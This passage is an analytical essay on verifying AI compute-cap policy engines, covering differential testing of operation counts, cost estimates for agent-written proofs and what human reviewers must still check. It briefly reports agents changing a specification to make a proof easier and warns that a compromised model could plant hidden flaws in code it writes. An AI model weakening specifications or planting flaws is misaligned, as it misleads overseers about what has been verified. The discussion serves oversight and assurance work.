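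Differential testing is especially good at finding differences in how programmers count operations. Most of the arithmetic in AI training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which a chip can do with one instruction called a multiply-add. Engineers usually count a multiply-add as two floating-point operations, but a programmer could easily count it as one if the specification says only "operation".

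Suppose vendor A's engine counts two and vendor B's counts one, and both enforce a cap of 10²⁶. If we ignore all other arithmetic, the same policy has these effects:

| Chips used for the run | Multiply-adds allowed before the cap |
|---|---|
| Vendor A's | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Vendor B's | 10 × 10²⁵ |
| Half the work on each | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |

Vendor B's customers can do twice as much training as vendor A's. A cluster with chips from both vendors has a third limit, because its log adds together counts that measure different things.

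Engineers could easily miss this difference if they compared only the final decisions. Both engines permit any run below 5 × 10²⁵ multiply-adds and stop any run above 10 × 10²⁵, so their decisions can differ only between those thresholds. If test runs are chosen at random, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ multiply-adds, only 4.3% fall in that range. There is a 42% chance that none of twenty such tests does.

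Comparing the running totals reveals the problem immediately. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiply-adds, so A's total rises by 2 billion and B's by 1 billion. The specification should therefore require engines to report their totals during tests, even if chips in use report only "proceed" or "stop".

With one shared engine, every chip would apply the same limit, so there would be no disagreement to notice even if the limit were half or double what the approvers intended. Two engines would also agree if both counted one where the approvers meant two. To catch that error, somebody has to work out a few totals by hand from the approvers' definition and add them to the tests.

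### How AI has changed the price of a proof

In 2026, AI agents made it possible to verify real system software with much less labor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, a teaching version of the Unix kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The work took 102 days, including the time to build a new proof framework. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4. The two projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough, but xv6 runs on several processor cores at once and was not designed to be verified, both of which make verification harder.

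The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof. The researchers did not have to read them because a separate program, Rocq, checks each step, but they wrote 6,058 prompts and spent a lot of effort on the overall plan. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and two in the tools that describe the processor.

Updating proofs became easier by an even wider margin. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved the machine code itself correct, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but almost any change to the source rearranges the machine code and breaks the proof. An agent repaired the proofs within several hours each time. If that works for policy engines, frequent updates will no longer be a strong argument against proving them correct. Vendors with different processors would each need a proof of their own machine code, even if they shared an engine, but agents could do much of that work too.

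In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports that agents wrote and verified security software, including cryptography and network protocols, at roughly 1/20 to 1/40 of the supervision cost of comparable work by hand. For most of this code, the proof covers only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. An engine could pass such a proof and still count returning data twice. The prover also missed some defects that turned up in human review, in tests with known answers, or when the software communicated with other implementations.

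Agents have also become good at verified translation. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that models translated 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language without help, and proved the translations correct. After people spent about two days on six very hard statements, the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole task would have taken people 2.75 years. Nobody had to define correctness for each statement, since a translation only has to match the original. A vendor could use this method to get a second policy engine cheaply, but even a perfect translation would contain all the original's mistakes about the rules.

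### What people still have to read

A proof guarantees only what its theorem states. At one stage, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof that files survive a power failure was worthless because the theorem assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished. Earlier in the project, agents had sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier.

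A regulator should therefore have the final theorem read by people who did not direct the agents. Reading it is a substantial job. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, only about 2,000 fewer than the kernel itself has, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor.

The theorem also limits what the system may output without requiring it to output anything. A similar theorem for a policy engine would rule out wrong decisions, but the engine could still fail to return a decision, leaving a chip that is waiting for permission locked. The regulator would therefore need a separate proof that the engine always reaches a decision.

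In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues that reviewers should concentrate on the specification, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time. In his example, one coding agent built another from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built a working copy of itself. But he warns that a compromised model could insert the same hidden flaw into everything it writes. Reviewing only the specification is therefore too risky for governance firmware unless a proof shows that the code meets it.

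### One proved engine or several cheap ones

Cheaper code and proofs weaken the cost objection to separate engines. Suppose AI cuts E from 100 person-months to 20 and the cost of reviewing each engine's updates from 3 to 1, but leaves common work and integration unchanged. These figures are invented too:

| Five vendors, person-months over five years | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared engine | 460 | 340 |
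| Separate engines | 1,100 | 500 |
| Extra cost of separate engines | 640 | 160 |

One proved engine may still be a better purchase than several unproved ones. A proof would have caught the circle mistake that spoiled many of the votes in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. The formal specification would have to state that the points fit if some circle of the given radius contains them all, and no program that used the wrong circle could satisfy that. One proved engine would therefore have done better than the vote on the cases where the vote did worst.

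A proof might not have exposed the ambiguous angle in the same experiment. Whoever wrote the formal specification would have had to choose one reading, perhaps without noticing the other, and the engine would then have been proved to match that reading. Several cheap engines written from the original document would have exposed the ambiguity when they disagreed. The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with cheap engines built first to find gaps in the specification before anyone proves the correctness of the engine that vendors will ship.

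A vendor could also prove a second engine correct and ship both, for far less money than this would have taken when seL4 was new. The second engine would mainly protect against errors in the proof tools and the processor description, and only if it used different ones. An agent found such an error while moving Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proofs from Rocq to Lean. The Lean version of the processor description handled "and" and "or" incorrectly. They found this bug by using a second proof system on the same kernel, without writing a second kernel.
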